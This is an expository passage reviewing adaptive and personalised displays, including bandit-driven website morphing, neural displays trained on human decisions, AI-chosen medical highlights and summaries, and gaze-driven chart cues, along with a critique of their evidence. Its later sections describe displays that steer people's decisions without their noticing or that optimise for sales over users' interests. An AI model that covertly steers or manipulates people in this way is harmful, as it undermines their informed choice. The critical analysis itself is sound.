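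$$R(\alpha,\beta) = \max\left\{\frac{G}{1-a},\ \ \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\big[1 + aR(\alpha+1,\beta)\big] + \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\,aR(\alpha,\beta+1)\right\}$$

$R$ is the total value of choosing well from now on. The first option is to use the known design forever, and the second is to try the uncertain design on one visitor, update the counts and continue from there. The factor $a$ is the value of the next visitor's purchase relative to the current visitor's. Hauser and colleagues calculate that it would be about 0.999999 for a site with 100,000 visitors a year. The Gittins index is the value of $G$ at which the two options are equally good. Gittins proved that, if the visitor's type is known, always showing the design with the highest index is the best possible policy.

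The index is well above the estimated purchase probability when the system has little experience of a design, and it falls towards the estimate as experience grows. In one simulation of a single type of visitor, the indices for all eight designs started near 0.7, although the best design's true purchase probability was about 0.40. The system experimented until about the 1,200th visitor. Around the 2,500th, chance results led it to switch briefly to the second-best design. Over 5,000 visitors, it still achieved 97 per cent of the purchases it would have achieved if it had known the best design from the start.

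When the system has only probabilities for the visitor's type, it averages each design's indices, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the indices are as follows (again invented).

| | Detailed design | Brief design |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic visitor | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Holistic visitor | 0.33 | 0.41 |

Before any clicks, the system treats analytic and holistic visitors as equally likely, and the brief design has the higher average index, 0.385 against 0.375. When the chance that the visitor is analytic reaches 78 per cent, the detailed design has the higher average, 0.40 against 0.37, and the site switches to it. If the visitor then buys, the system adds 0.78 of a purchase to the detailed design's count for analytic visitors and 0.22 to its count for holistic ones. Averaging the indices in this way is close to optimal in earlier tests, but Hauser, Urban and colleagues (2009), in *Response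 to Comments on "Website Morphing"*, agree with Gittins that this is not guaranteed.

### The BT projection

To estimate the benefit of matching a website to visitors' thinking styles, Hauser and colleagues recruited 835 current and potential broadband users from an online panel. Each rated their likelihood of buying before and after exploring one randomly chosen design. The researchers used these ratings to set the 128 purchase probabilities, then simulated 80,000 visitors who bought at those rates.

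| Policy in the simulation | Visitors who buy |
|---|---|
| A random design for each visitor | 32.05% |
| One design for everyone, found by the bandit algorithm | 36.25% |
| Matched to style, site as built, 10 clicks | 36.46% |
| Matched to style, improved site, 10 clicks | 38.44% |
| Matched to style, style known perfectly | 38.79% |

The paper's projected rise in purchase intentions is almost 20 per cent for the improved site, and 21 per cent with perfect knowledge of visitors' cognitive styles, both measured against random designs. A company could get about two thirds of that gain without knowing anything about style, by testing eight designs and keeping the best. Hauser and colleagues justify the random baseline by arguing that a company which ignores cognitive style is in effect choosing a design at random. Calculated as for tables and graphs, the gain over the best fixed display is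 about 6 per cent for the improved site and 7 per cent with perfect knowledge.

The improved site was a simulated version of BT's site in which the links differed more clearly, so that clicks would reveal more about a visitor's thinking style. On BT's actual site, matching beat the best single design by 0.2 percentage points. The researchers projected that finding the best design would be worth $52.3 million in revenue, and that matching would add $2.6 million on the existing site or $27.4 million on the improved one.

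Even these gains may be too high because some of the differences are probably noise, as with the tables and graphs. The study had 835 respondents, an average of six or seven for each combination of type and design. The researchers smoothed the estimates with a regression, but then ran the simulation as if the smoothed estimates were exact.

The simulation also assumes that switching designs does no harm, that only the final design affects the purchase and that nobody leaves early. Hauser, Liberali and Urban (2014), in *Website Morphing 2.0*, dropped all three assumptions and let the algorithm decide when to change the site. Changing early gives the visitor longer with the better design, but waiting gives the system more clicks to judge by. In a simulation based on a Japanese bank's loan website, the new method achieved 63 per cent of the gain over random designs that was possible with perfect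 information, and the 2009 method achieved 12 per cent. One design for everyone achieved 54 per cent on a similar scale in the BT simulation, so a good deal of the bank's 63 per cent could come from finding a generally better design.

According to *Morphing Banner Advertising* (Urban, Liberali and colleagues, 2014), BT never ran a live test large enough to check the projection. An earlier live trial of website morphing by some of the same researchers had too few visitors for a significant result.

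### Banner advertisements on CNET

Urban and colleagues ran the first large live test on CNET, a technology news and reviews site, for about a month in 2011. CNET's agency designed five square banners and three wide ones for the top of the page, all advertising refurbished HTC phones from AT&T. The banners varied in pictures, colours, links and amount of product detail. The researchers used a survey of 1,292 CNET users to link clicks to thinking style. This time they sorted visitors into four types by crossing impulsive or deliberative with analytic or holistic. The system chose a banner only after a visitor had made five clicks, including those from earlier visits.

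Altogether, 116,168 people saw 451,524 banners. The system chose banners for about 70 per cent of the visitors, and the control group saw random ones.

| Click-through rate | Matched banner | Random banner |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-related pages, per banner | 0.307% | 0.168% |
| Phone-related pages, per person | 0.250% | 0.127% |
| Other pages, per banner | 0.151% | 0.160% |
| Other pages, per person | 0.144% | 0.197% |

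Matching nearly doubled click-through on phone-related pages, which carried 13 per cent of the banners. On the other pages, matched banners did slightly worse per banner and 27 per cent worse per person, though neither difference was significant at the 0.05 level. The effect of matching differed statistically significantly between the two kinds of page. Urban and colleagues had reason to expect this, because earlier advertising research suggests that the quality of a message matters more when people care about its subject.

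Combining the two kinds of page gives a much smaller effect. The matched group clicked on 0.172 per cent of all banners and the control group on 0.161 per cent, a gap that chance could easily produce. The share of people who clicked was 0.173 per cent in the matched group and 0.177 per cent in the control group. Judging from the published rates, the near-doubling per person on phone pages comes from roughly 56 people who clicked in the matched group and 12 in the control group. A site could reasonably match banners only on relevant pages, but the gain is uncertain.

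As in the BT projection, the comparison does not show whether matching beats the best single banner, because the control used random banners, which are easier to beat. Among the wide banners, one was best for all four types of visitor. Urban and colleagues' estimates imply that showing it to everyone would draw about 21 per cent more clicks than choosing at random.

Among the square banners, the best one differed by visitor type. Weighted by group size, the estimated click-through rates are 0.404 per cent for random banners, 0.459 for the best single banner and 0.494 for the best banner for each type, so perfect matching would beat the best fixed choice by about 8 per cent. The banners the system actually showed come out at 0.403 per cent, about the same as random, because it was still experimenting and often showed weaker ones. The estimates are about twice the rates CNET recorded, so only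 the comparisons between them are useful, and the estimates for rarely shown banners are rough. Urban and colleagues think the assignments would have improved with a longer run. Learning is slow when only one or two people in a thousand click, even with 80,000 visitors in the matched group.

### The car-buying experiment

Clicks are weak evidence that an advertisement has changed anyone's mind, so Urban and colleagues also ran a three-session experiment over four and a half weeks with 588 people who planned to buy a car or truck within three years. In the first session, participants rated banners and said how close they were to buying. Two weeks later, they answered 29 questions about cognitive style. In the last session, they explored a mock car-information site that showed Chevrolet banners.

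The researchers used the ratings and questionnaires to match people with banners, without a bandit algorithm. The 421 people in the test group saw the two new banners that had scored best for their combination of thinking style and buying stage. The 167 in the control group saw banners that Chevrolet was already using. In both groups, each person saw vehicles of the body type they preferred.

In the test group, 15.9 per cent clicked at least one banner, compared with 9.6 per cent in the control group. In the test group, 42.8 per cent would consider buying a Chevrolet, compared with 32.9 per cent in the control group. The average stated likelihood of buying one, on a five-point scale, was 3.28 in the test group and 3.05 in the control group.

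Matching was not the only difference between the new banners and Chevrolet's, so the new ones may have been better advertisements. Urban and colleagues reply that participants had rated the Chevrolet banners higher on average, 3.70 against 3.36 out of five, which should bias the comparison against matching. But participants rated Chevrolet's banners higher than even the best new ones, then clicked the new ones more than three times as often per showing. Either matching has a very large effect, or ratings are a poor guide to what people click. If they are a poor guide, they aren't good evidence that the control was fair. The experiment needed a third group that saw the same two new banners regardless of each visitor's thinking style.

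It also cannot separate the effect of matching thinking style from the effect of matching buying stage. For instance, an impulsive person who was ready to buy saw a banner linking to a map of dealers, which might be useful to anyone about to buy a car.

### The dispute over cognitive styles

Questionnaires do not always measure cognitive styles well. Reliability is a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently a set of questions measures the same thing, and researchers often want at least 0.7. In the BT study, it was 0.80 for leader or follower, but only 0.55 for impulsive or deliberative and 0.56 for a scale that combined analytic with visual and holistic with verbal. The study used only one question to distinguish readers from listeners. The scales for car buyers were more reliable, at 0.87 for both styles.

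Hauser and colleagues then split each scale at the median, so two people with nearly identical answers could be classified as opposite types. Part of the impulsive scale came from short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. People who gave that answer counted as impulsive, and those who gave any other answer, right or wrong, counted as deliberative.

In BT's click data, people with different thinking styles differed little in the links they preferred. The researchers estimated how each of the four styles changed people's liking for ten features of links, and only five of the 40 effects were clearly different from zero. Four of those five involved the scale that runs from analytic and visual to holistic and verbal. Yet people at the visual end liked graphical content hardly any more than people at the verbal end did. In *Discussion of the Article "Website Morphing"*, Gelman (2009) suggested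 simulating clicks from the fitted model and comparing them with real ones. Hauser and colleagues agreed that this would be valuable but had not done it.

Even a well-measured thinking style might not help in choosing a display. Education researchers have studied this question for decades as "learning styles". In 2008 the psychologist Harold Pashler and three colleagues reviewed that research and set out what would count as support for matching teaching to style. Experimenters would have to randomly assign learners of each style to different teaching methods and find that the best method for one style was worse for another. An adaptive display needs the same crossover to beat a fixed one. Pashler and colleagues found very few studies with a suitable design, and several of those contradicted the idea of matching.

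Hauser and colleagues did not respond to the education research, but they argue that low reliability adds noise, so better scales should produce larger gains. They also report that the styles as measured appeared to affect purchase probabilities. They note that the system does not depend on the designers' theory about which design suits which style, because the bandit algorithm learns that from purchases. In their response to comments, they add that the system would also work with other visitor descriptions, such as gender, which the economist Hal Varian had suggested.

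Learning from purchases helps, but mostly by limiting the harm. If style made no difference to what sells, the algorithm would eventually show every type the same design. BT would end up with the best fixed site, but more slowly, because the evidence would be spread over 128 combinations instead of eight. The education evidence may also apply only partly, because people might buy more from a site that suits their taste without understanding the plans any better.

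Later work in this line has moved away from thinking style. In *Morphing for Consumer Dynamics*, Liberali and Ferecatu (2022) adapt a site to how close the visitor is to acting, for example by buying or donating. They infer this from behaviour using a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a person moves between states that can't be observed directly. Their bandit algorithm balances making an immediate sale against nudging the visitor towards a state in which a sale is more likely. They tested it in a field study on a university's MBA website and on an experimental online shop. In the abstract, they describe both tests as a proof of concept and give neither the control condition nor the size of any gain.

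How close a visitor is to buying is a more plausible reason to change a page than their thinking style, because someone comparing prices and someone entering an address need different things. It also changes during a visit, so the system has to keep updating its guess. In *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics*, Li and Stoltz (2026) analyse how much a bandit algorithm can lose while it is still estimating the hidden Markov model that describes such changes. Their work is mathematical and includes no test on visitors.

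### What counts as success

BT's system scores a visit as a success if the visitor buys broadband from BT. A visitor who compares the plans carefully and correctly concludes that a rival is cheaper counts as a failure, as does one who gives up in confusion. On CNET, success was a click on an advertisement. The car experiment measured interest in Chevrolet, whether or not a Chevrolet suited the buyer. These outcomes matter to sellers, but they don't show that anyone made a better decision.

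The algorithm would work with any yes-or-no outcome. A broadband site could score a visit by whether the household chose the cheapest plan that met its needs, provided the site knew those needs. The same kind of algorithm can choose which AI help to show a person, with a correct decision as the reward. Changing the reward could change which design the algorithm selects. BT's respondents generally preferred links to more information over links to less, but the researchers did not measure which kind helped people pick a suitable plan.

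## Displays trained on people's decisions and on what experts look at

BT's designers made the eight website designs, and the algorithm only chose among them. A neural network can also produce the display itself and keep adjusting it until people make good decisions with it. In *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) train the display against the correct answer, a method they call Mind Composed with Machine. Researchers in Pittsburgh, working with hospital records, trained models to predict which patient data a doctor will want to see. Their system learns from doctors' choices, which may be wrong.

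### Training a display through an imitation of its user

A neural network that classifies loan applications has two parts. The early layers turn the application into a short list of numbers, and the last layer turns those numbers into a prediction. Hilgard and colleagues remove the last layer and put a person in its place. The numbers now control a picture, such as the positions of points on a plot or the expression on a face, and the person decides after looking at it. Training aims for

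$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(y_i,\ h(\phi_\theta(x_i))\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a case, $y_i$ is its correct answer, and $\phi_\theta$ is a network with adjustable settings $\theta$ that turns the case into the numbers used to draw the picture. The person's decision on seeing the picture is $h$, and $\ell$ measures how serious a mistake is. The aim is to find the settings that lead people to make the fewest serious mistakes over all $m$ cases.

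Networks learn by calculating how a slight change in each setting would change the error. If $z$ stands for the numbers behind the picture, the calculation has three factors:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}$$

The middle factor is how the person's decision would change if the picture changed slightly. Nobody has a formula for that, so the calculation stops there. Hilgard and colleagues get round the problem with a second small network, written $\hat{h}$, that learns to imitate people's decisions and does have a formula. Training repeats three steps:

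1. Show people pictures from the current version of the first network and record their decisions.
2. Train the second network to predict those decisions from the numbers behind the pictures.
3. Hold the second network still, and adjust the first until the imitated decisions are as accurate as possible.

The imitation can be rough, as long as it points the first network in a helpful direction. It is only reliable for pictures like the ones people have recently seen, so the researchers have to collect new human decisions after each adjustment. It also lets them train on many more cases than people have judged. In the first round of the loan experiment, about five people judged each of 400 loans, and the researchers then used the imitation to train on a set of about 76,000.

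### Point clouds, loans and simulated doctors

Hilgard and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. In the simplest, each case was a three-dimensional cloud of 40 points that forms an X or an O when seen from the right angle. Twelve computer science students identified the letters from flat views of the clouds, in rounds of 15, and the network adjusted the angle between rounds. Accuracy rose from 68 per cent in the first round to 91 per cent in the fifth. Practice explains little of this, because students improved by only 3 percentage points between the first round of a training phase and the first round of the test, when the angle was again arbitrary. A machine classifier could identify every letter from the starting view but people could not, so people cannot necessarily use a display just because it contains all the information.

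Nine of the 12 students reached 100 per cent, so for the overall average to be 91, the other three must have averaged about 64 per cent, no better than the typical student at the start. The session also ended as soon as a student got all 15 right, which slightly inflates the final average.

The loan task used real loans from Lending Club, an online lender, about half of which had ended in default. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, decided whether to approve each one. Next to the application they saw the face of an "algorithmic assistant". The face was built from photographs of one actor, and its expression varied along dimensions such as happiness, trustworthiness and direction of gaze. The researchers made sure participants knew the face was not the applicant's, but did not tell them how to interpret it.

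| What people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application data only | 57.5% |
| Data and the trained face | 69% |
| Data and the model's predicted probability of repayment | 70% |
| No person, the model alone | 73% |

The face helped a good deal, but a plain number helped as much. Hilgard and colleagues wanted to know whether a face could convey advice that people have to think about. They did not aim to beat the number, which they expected crowd workers simply to follow. Of the participants who saw the face, 83 per cent said they had relied on the data at least as much as on the advice, compared with 47 per cent of those who saw the number.

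The faces conveyed more than a yes or no, since accuracy fell when the researchers swapped faces between loans for which the imitation network predicted the same decision. The researchers had added a third network that tried to reconstruct the application from the face, because without it the faces could collapse into two stock expressions. From the face, a simple linear model could recover 79 per cent of the variation in interest rates, 57 per cent in loan length, 23 per cent in income and 13 per cent in years in employment, but none in the ratio of debt to income. Trustworthiness helped to encode every feature, while anger encoded almost none. Sadness was associated with the interest rate and happiness with the length of the loan, so sadness and happiness did not work as opposites.

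In the third task, Hilgard and colleagues replaced human participants with simulated emergency doctors, who judged a patient's risk with the help of a scoring formula. True risk depended on diabetes, cardiovascular disease and how long the patient had waited before coming in. Only the doctor knew how long the patient had waited, but the formula could also use race and income, which are correlated with waiting.

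For example, a patient with both diseases and a wait worth 2 points has a true risk of 4. The best-fitting formula will use race and income as stand-ins for the wait, and might give this patient 3.5 (an invented figure). A doctor who then adds 2 for the wait counts it twice and gets 5.5. A formula that gives 1 point for each disease and ignores race and income scores the patient at 2, so the doctor gets the correct total of 4 after adding 2 for the wait.

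| Simulated doctor | Accuracy with the ordinary formula | Accuracy with the trained formula |
|---|---|---|
| Always adds the wait | 67.4% | 100% |
| Adds it less often when the formula relies on race or income | 89.4% | 100% |
| The same, but only notices long waits | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Never adds it | 89.1% | 89.1% |

The ordinary formula scored 89 per cent on its own, much better than a simulated doctor who always corrected it. The researchers wrote the rules that the simulated doctors followed, so the results show that the method can exploit such habits if doctors have them, but not whether they do.

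In two of the three tasks, the method ended with a fixed display, which was one viewing angle per student in one task and one formula for all patients in the other. It is therefore mostly a way to find a good fixed display, sometimes a different one for each person. The avatar in the third task changes from loan to loan, but it is also a single form of display, and it did no better than the number.

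### Choosing examples that look alike to people

A system can also help by showing similar past cases whose answers are known. If someone is deciding whether a photograph shows a butterfly or a moth, the system might show the most similar past example of each. This only works if the system's measure of similarity matches the person's. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that the two often don't match when a network is trained only to classify, because the network can separate the classes using patterns that people never notice.

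They therefore collected human judgments. Crowd workers saw a reference image and two candidates, and picked the candidate that looked more like the reference. Eighty people made 4,000 such judgments about butterflies and moths, and 100 people made 2,000 about chest X-rays. The researchers then trained a network to classify correctly and to agree with these judgments, giving both goals equal weight. For the second goal, the penalty for each judgment is

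$$\max\big(d(x^r, x^+) - d(x^r, x^-) + 1,\ 0\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two images inside the network, $x^r$ is the reference, $x^+$ is the candidate people picked and $x^-$ is the other one. If the picked image is at distance 2 and the other at distance 5, the penalty is zero. If the distances are the other way round, it is 4, and training pulls the picked image closer.

Thirty new crowd workers in each condition then classified test images, each shown beside one labelled example from every class. The workers did not see the network's prediction.

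| Source of the examples | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia on an X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on labels and human judgments | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Network trained on labels only | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random examples from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |

Examples from the ordinary classifier were worse than random ones for the insects and no better for the X-rays, although that classifier was right about 97 per cent of the time on its own. Choosing examples by the model's accuracy could therefore have left users worse off than choosing them at random.

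The reason the new examples worked so well is less clear. Liu and colleagues asked people which network's example looked more like the test image. People picked the new network's example only 53 per cent of the time for insects and 52 per cent for X-rays, and the X-ray result could easily be chance. Those comparisons covered only examples from the class the network predicted. The example from the other class may matter more, since people go wrong when it looks too much like the test image.

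Random examples are also an easy baseline to beat. Each insect class contained only two species, so a fixed sheet with one clear photograph of each of the four species might have done nearly as well as the adaptive examples, but Liu and colleagues did not test one. The X-ray participants had no medical training, so the experiment is not evidence that radiologists would benefit.

### Predicting what an intensive-care doctor will look for

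Medical records hold far more than anyone can read. One estimate found that a children's intensive care unit generated about 1,348 new data points per patient per day. In *Using machine learning to selectively highlight patient information* (2019), King, Cooper and colleagues in Pittsburgh describe a "learning electronic medical record" that predicts which items a doctor will want and highlights them.

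To train it, 11 intensive-care doctors reviewed 178 past patients with acute kidney or respiratory failure. For each patient, the doctor read the record up to 8 a.m. on a random day, then saw the next 24 hours of data and prepared to present the case at morning rounds, when the team discusses each patient. The doctor then ticked the items that mattered for the presentation. The researchers trained a separate model for each item, such as blood glucose, to predict from the rest of the record whether a doctor would tick it. The record contained 865 kinds of item, but only 80 were ticked often enough to train a model. Of those 80 models, the researchers kept the 25 that did best on the training cases.

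They tested these models on 18 new patients with 12 doctors, five of whom had also helped with the training data. The system highlighted about 15 items per patient on average. Doctors wanted 52 per cent of these items, compared with 15 per cent of items highlighted at random. The system highlighted 77 per cent of the items doctors wanted from the 25 kinds it could predict, and 43 per cent of all the items they wanted.

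Random highlighting is again an easy comparison. A harder one is a fixed display that highlights the same items for every patient. The team's follow-up, King, Cooper and colleagues' *Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data* (2020), lists how often doctors ticked each of 68 items in 68 reviews, which appear to come from the same test. The 15 most popular items, including blood pressure (61 ticks), creatinine, a measure of kidney function (59), and white blood cell count (50), together got 560 ticks out of a possible 1,020. Highlighting those 15 for every patient would therefore have been right about 55 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the adaptive display. The fixed list has an advantage because it is drawn from the same reviews on which it is judged, but one could guess without machine learning that doctors want to see creatinine in patients with kidney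 failure. On these figures, adapting the highlights to the patient gained little or nothing.

The evaluation also measured how long doctors took to prepare. Each doctor saw some patients in the ordinary display, some with highlights added to the full record, and some with only the highlighted items visible.

| Display | Average preparation time |
|---|---|
| Full record | 140 seconds |
| Full record with highlights | 146 seconds |
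| Highlighted items only | 115 seconds |

Highlighting information in the full record saved no time. Showing only the highlighted information saved about 25 seconds compared with the ordinary display, but the difference was significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.09). The test also treated 216 reviews from 12 people as independent, which further weakens the evidence.

Doctors first presented a patient using only the highlighted items, then saw the rest of the record and could revise their presentation. In 13 of 72 reviews (18 per cent), they made a revision that they rated as having a major impact on the patient's care. King and colleagues say that a real system would never hide data completely. The alternative, highlighting items in the full record, made no measurable difference to speed. No independent judge assessed the quality of the presentations, and the patients were past cases,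 so the study could not measure effects on care.

### Eye tracking as training data

Ticking boxes takes doctors' time, and no hospital would ask for it during normal work. In the eye-tracking study, King and colleagues recorded where doctors looked instead, using a cheap tracker sold for computer games. If a doctor's gaze rested on an item for at least 250 milliseconds, roughly the length of one fixation in reading, the item counted as wanted. (Displays that respond to gaze as it happens are the subject of the next section. Here the gaze only supplies training data.)

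The researchers discarded 44 of the 178 training cases because the tracker had lost track of the doctor's eyes or the doctor had skipped the ticking step. They trained one set of models on gaze and another on ticks from the remaining 134 cases, then tested both on the doctors' ticks for the 18 new patients. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a review in which the doctor wanted the item than to one in which the doctor did not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

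The two sets did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.40), and King and colleagues conclude that eye tracking can replace manual marking. But both sets predicted poorly, with a median score of about 0.53 each, calculated from the 68 published pairs. Twenty-seven of the 68 tick-trained models scored below 0.5, including those for blood pressure and creatinine. Some models predicted well, such as those for two liver enzymes, whose tick-trained versions scored 0.97 and 0.96. Two sets of models that are mostly near chance will have similar scores whatever the quality of their training data, so the comparison is weak evidence that gaze data are as good as manual marks. King and colleagues attribute the low scores to the small training set, and in earlier work their models improved as they added cases.

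### AI summaries of patient records

More recent systems use a language model to summarise the record, which filters information much more heavily than highlighting does. Hospitals have adopted these tools quickly, and most evaluations measure time or how the work feels to users.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports a 2025 laboratory test in which eight physicians answered questions about patients with and without AI summaries. The summaries did not save a statistically significant amount of time, but all eight physicians said they were likely to use the tool in practice, and seven expected it to make them faster. Some had ignored the summaries after noticing what they thought were small mistakes. The researchers suggest that the test underestimates the tool because hospital doctors return to a record many times between interruptions,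 which is plausible but needs its own test.

In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, a study of 17 clinicians in outpatient clinics, average measured review time per visit fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds in the six months before the tool arrived to 3 minutes 4 seconds in the six months after. The study had no control group, so anything else that changed in that year could account for the difference. Clinicians who were slowest at first improved most, and the researchers infer that the tool suits them best. This pattern is weak evidence, because people with unusually high figures in one period tend to have more ordinary ones in the next, with or without a new tool.

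Radiation oncology clinicians who received a daily AI summary of their patients estimated time savings totaling about 560 minutes a day across all respondents (*The Daily Dose*, 2026). The savings they reported did not always coincide with less time spent reading records.

Doctors have to check AI-generated summaries, which takes effort. In the breast surgery pilot study *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians had to correct errors in 40 per cent of cases and found the summary not thorough enough in 45 per cent. The study did not show a clear drop in mental load. Adjusting the output to each clinician's preferred format added to the work, which counts against personalised displays that users have to set up themselves.

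A larger randomised trial has the design these studies lack. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* assigned 284 outpatient physicians to either use an AI summary tool built into their record system or continue as usual for 90 days. The trial began in February 2026 and was due to end in May, according to Tundra Space's *An Evaluation of Epic EHR AI Outpatient Chart Summarization*, a copy of its registry entry. The main outcome is physicians' own rating of their task load, and a secondary outcome is time recorded in the system's logs. As with the managers' chatbot, a lighter load would not show that decisions had improved.

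None of the figures from these summary studies measures whether doctors made better decisions or patients received better care. The closest is the error rate in the breast surgery pilot, which covers errors in the summaries, not in the decisions of doctors who used them. Accuracy matters because language models make things up. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* cites comparative studies in which AI-written medical documents contained invented findings, omissions and sometimes harmful recommendations.

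### Steering people without their noticing

A display trained to change decisions may do so in ways its users cannot see. The loan experiment offers some evidence of this. In the first round, before any training, the faces were arbitrary, but people still used them and did worse than people who saw only the application.

In an earlier version of the paper, Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues' *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans* (2019), participants said after the task whether they had relied mainly on the data, mainly on the advice or on both equally. Those who said they had relied on the data also became more accurate as the faces improved, and by the second round they were more accurate than people with no advice. Hilgard and colleagues offer three explanations: people misreported their method, the faces influenced them without their knowledge, or only people who were good at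 reading the data went on relying on it. The trend was not statistically significant, so the question is open. Still, the result makes it harder to interpret the 83 per cent who said they used the data at least as much as the advice.

Hilgard and colleagues argue that a face leaves people more freedom than a number does. When the model is unsure, a neutral face may send people back to the data, whereas a percentage can anchor them to a figure. But people can ask where a percentage came from, check it against past loans or decide to ignore it. A face's influence is harder to question, because few people could say how a slightly sadder face had affected their opinion of an applicant.

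The method can also be used for goals other than correct decisions, because the designer chooses the loss that the formula minimises. A lender could replace "the loan was repaid" with "the customer accepted the loan", and the same three steps would then train a face that sells loans, much as BT's algorithm learned to sell broadband. Hilgard and colleagues acknowledge that a system's goals may conflict with its users' goals. They add that a system must learn people's biases before it can correct them, and that information about those biases is sensitive.

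Liu and colleagues deliberately tested a "persuasive" policy that steers people towards the network's prediction. It shows the most similar example from the predicted class and the least similar example from the other class. The policy raised accuracy from 95.3 to 97.8 per cent on insects and from 79.1 to 90.0 per cent on X-rays. The network was right about 97 per cent of the time, so pushing people towards its answer nearly always helped. In the other 3 per cent of cases, the policy pushes people towards the wrong answer with no sign that it is doing so. Liu and colleagues used it only to test their method and warn that it could cause overreliance and may be unethical in practice.

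A policy like this is hard to detect from average accuracy because it improves accuracy on average. A better check is to compare people who saw the trained display with people who saw a neutral one, using only the cases the model gets wrong.

### Copying what experts overlook

The Pittsburgh system has a different weakness. It counts an item as relevant if doctors ticked it or looked at it, so if doctors habitually overlook a warning sign, the system learns not to highlight it. The usual scores measure agreement with the doctors, so they cannot reveal this problem.

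In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) show how much a model can learn from clinicians' behaviour alone. They trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million hospital admissions, using demographic details, information available at admission and first-day charges, but no test results. The models predicted deaths in hospital with a score of 0.89 on the same scale as before, close to the scores of published models that use the full record. A charge for a test shows that a clinician already suspected something, so the predictions may mostly reflect that suspicion. The Pittsburgh models' inputs also include clinicians' actions, such as whether a drug is currently prescribed.

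Copying could get worse over time. King and colleagues suggest that hospitals could record gaze continuously and keep retraining the system on it. But highlights attract the eye, and the system treats any item that a doctor looks at for 250 milliseconds as wanted. It would therefore learn partly from the effects of its own highlights, while items without highlights would get fewer looks and drop further down. King and colleagues do warn of automation bias, in which doctors fail to notice what the system has left out.

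Copying doctors' habits may still help. A doctor at the end of a night shift may forget an item that most colleagues would check, and a model trained on many doctors can show it. This benefit depends on whose habits the model learns. The doctors in the training data averaged 1.8 years in intensive care, and doctors who reviewed the same patient often disagreed about what was relevant. King and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced doctors.

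A system could also highlight a few randomly chosen items that its models rate as unimportant and record whether doctors find them useful, as a bandit algorithm would. This would catch items that doctors recognise as important once they see them, as they did in the 13 reviews with major revisions, but it would miss a sign whose importance no doctor recognises. To find such a sign, the system would have to train on what later happened to patients, as Hilgard and colleagues trained on whether borrowers repaid. A loan ends in repayment or default, but a patient's recovery depends on much besides what the doctor read, so the display's effect would be hard to detect and the system would need far more than 178 cases to learn from it.

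## Displays that respond to eye movements and body signals

The Pittsburgh system learned from doctors' gaze, but its highlights did not depend on where a doctor was looking at the time. Other systems continuously sense signals from the person, draw inferences from them and change the display as the person works. The person's reaction to each change alters the next signal.

An eye tracker is a camera that estimates, 60 or more times a second, where on a screen someone is looking. Software groups readings that stay in one place for about a tenth of a second into fixations. A run of fixations along a sentence is good evidence that the person is reading it. Inferring overload from a wider pupil or a sweaty finger takes a much longer chain of reasoning, which causes most of the problems with these displays.

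### Highlighting the bars a sentence describes

Newspaper articles often put a chart beside text that refers to it. If a sentence mentions car sales in India and China, the reader has to find those two bars among many. *Gaze-Driven Adaptive Interventions for Magazine-Style Narrative Visualizations* (Lallé, Toker and Conati, 2019) describes a system that used an eye tracker to help readers find the right bars. When a reader was partway through a sentence about the chart, the system drew thick black outlines around the bars the sentence described.

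The system drew the outlines once a reader's fixations on a sentence passed 40 per cent of the average made on it by earlier readers of the same texts, usually at about the tenth fixation. Those earlier readers had made 24 fixations on an average sentence of this kind, with averages from 8 for the shortest sentence to 45 for the longest. The researchers first tried 60 per cent, but five of six pilot readers felt the outlines appeared late, and fast readers often finished a sentence without triggering them. When the reader reached the next such sentence, the old outlines turned grey and new black ones appeared.

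Participants read 14 short texts, each with one bar chart. After each text they answered two questions about specific facts and picked a suitable alternative title. The comparison group of 56 people had read the same texts without highlights in an earlier study.

| | No highlights | Gaze-driven highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 71.9% | 74.4% |
| Reading time per text | 56.3 s | 60.1 s |

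Neither difference was significant. But the effect on accuracy depended on how well people read charts, which the researchers had measured with a standard test (interaction p = 0.0006). Among the third of participants with the lowest scores, accuracy was nearly 11 per cent higher with highlights. Highlights made no significant difference to accuracy among the third with the highest scores.

This resembles the pattern cognitive load theory predicts, in which help benefits novices most. But with highlights, the weakest chart readers were about 9 per cent more accurate than the strongest, who had seen the same highlights. If the highlights only made up for a missing skill, the weak readers should have caught up with the strong ones but not passed them. The highlights may have distracted skilled readers a little, or the groups may have differed in some other way, since the two sets of participants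 came from separate studies and were not randomly assigned.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of the benefit of showing highlights only to people who need them. Suppose the three skill groups were the same size and the weakest readers' 11 per cent gain means 11 percentage points. The overall average gain of 2.5 points then implies that the other two groups lost a little under 2 points on average. Showing highlights only to the weakest readers would raise the overall average by 3.7 points. That is about 1.2 points more than showing them to everyone, and the difference comes entirely from avoiding the other groups' losses, which could easily be noise.

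That estimate treats gaze-driven highlighting as the fixed display. A cheaper fixed display would print each sentence and its bars in a matching colour, with no need for an eye tracker. Lallé and colleagues cite studies in which colour-matching improved comprehension of text with diagrams, and another in which lines drawn from words to the matching data made searching faster. They argue, reasonably, that permanent cues become cluttered when a text refers to the chart many times, but the typical text in their experiment did so only three times. The experiment had no colour-matched group, so it can't show that tracking readers' eyes helped more than colour-matching would have.

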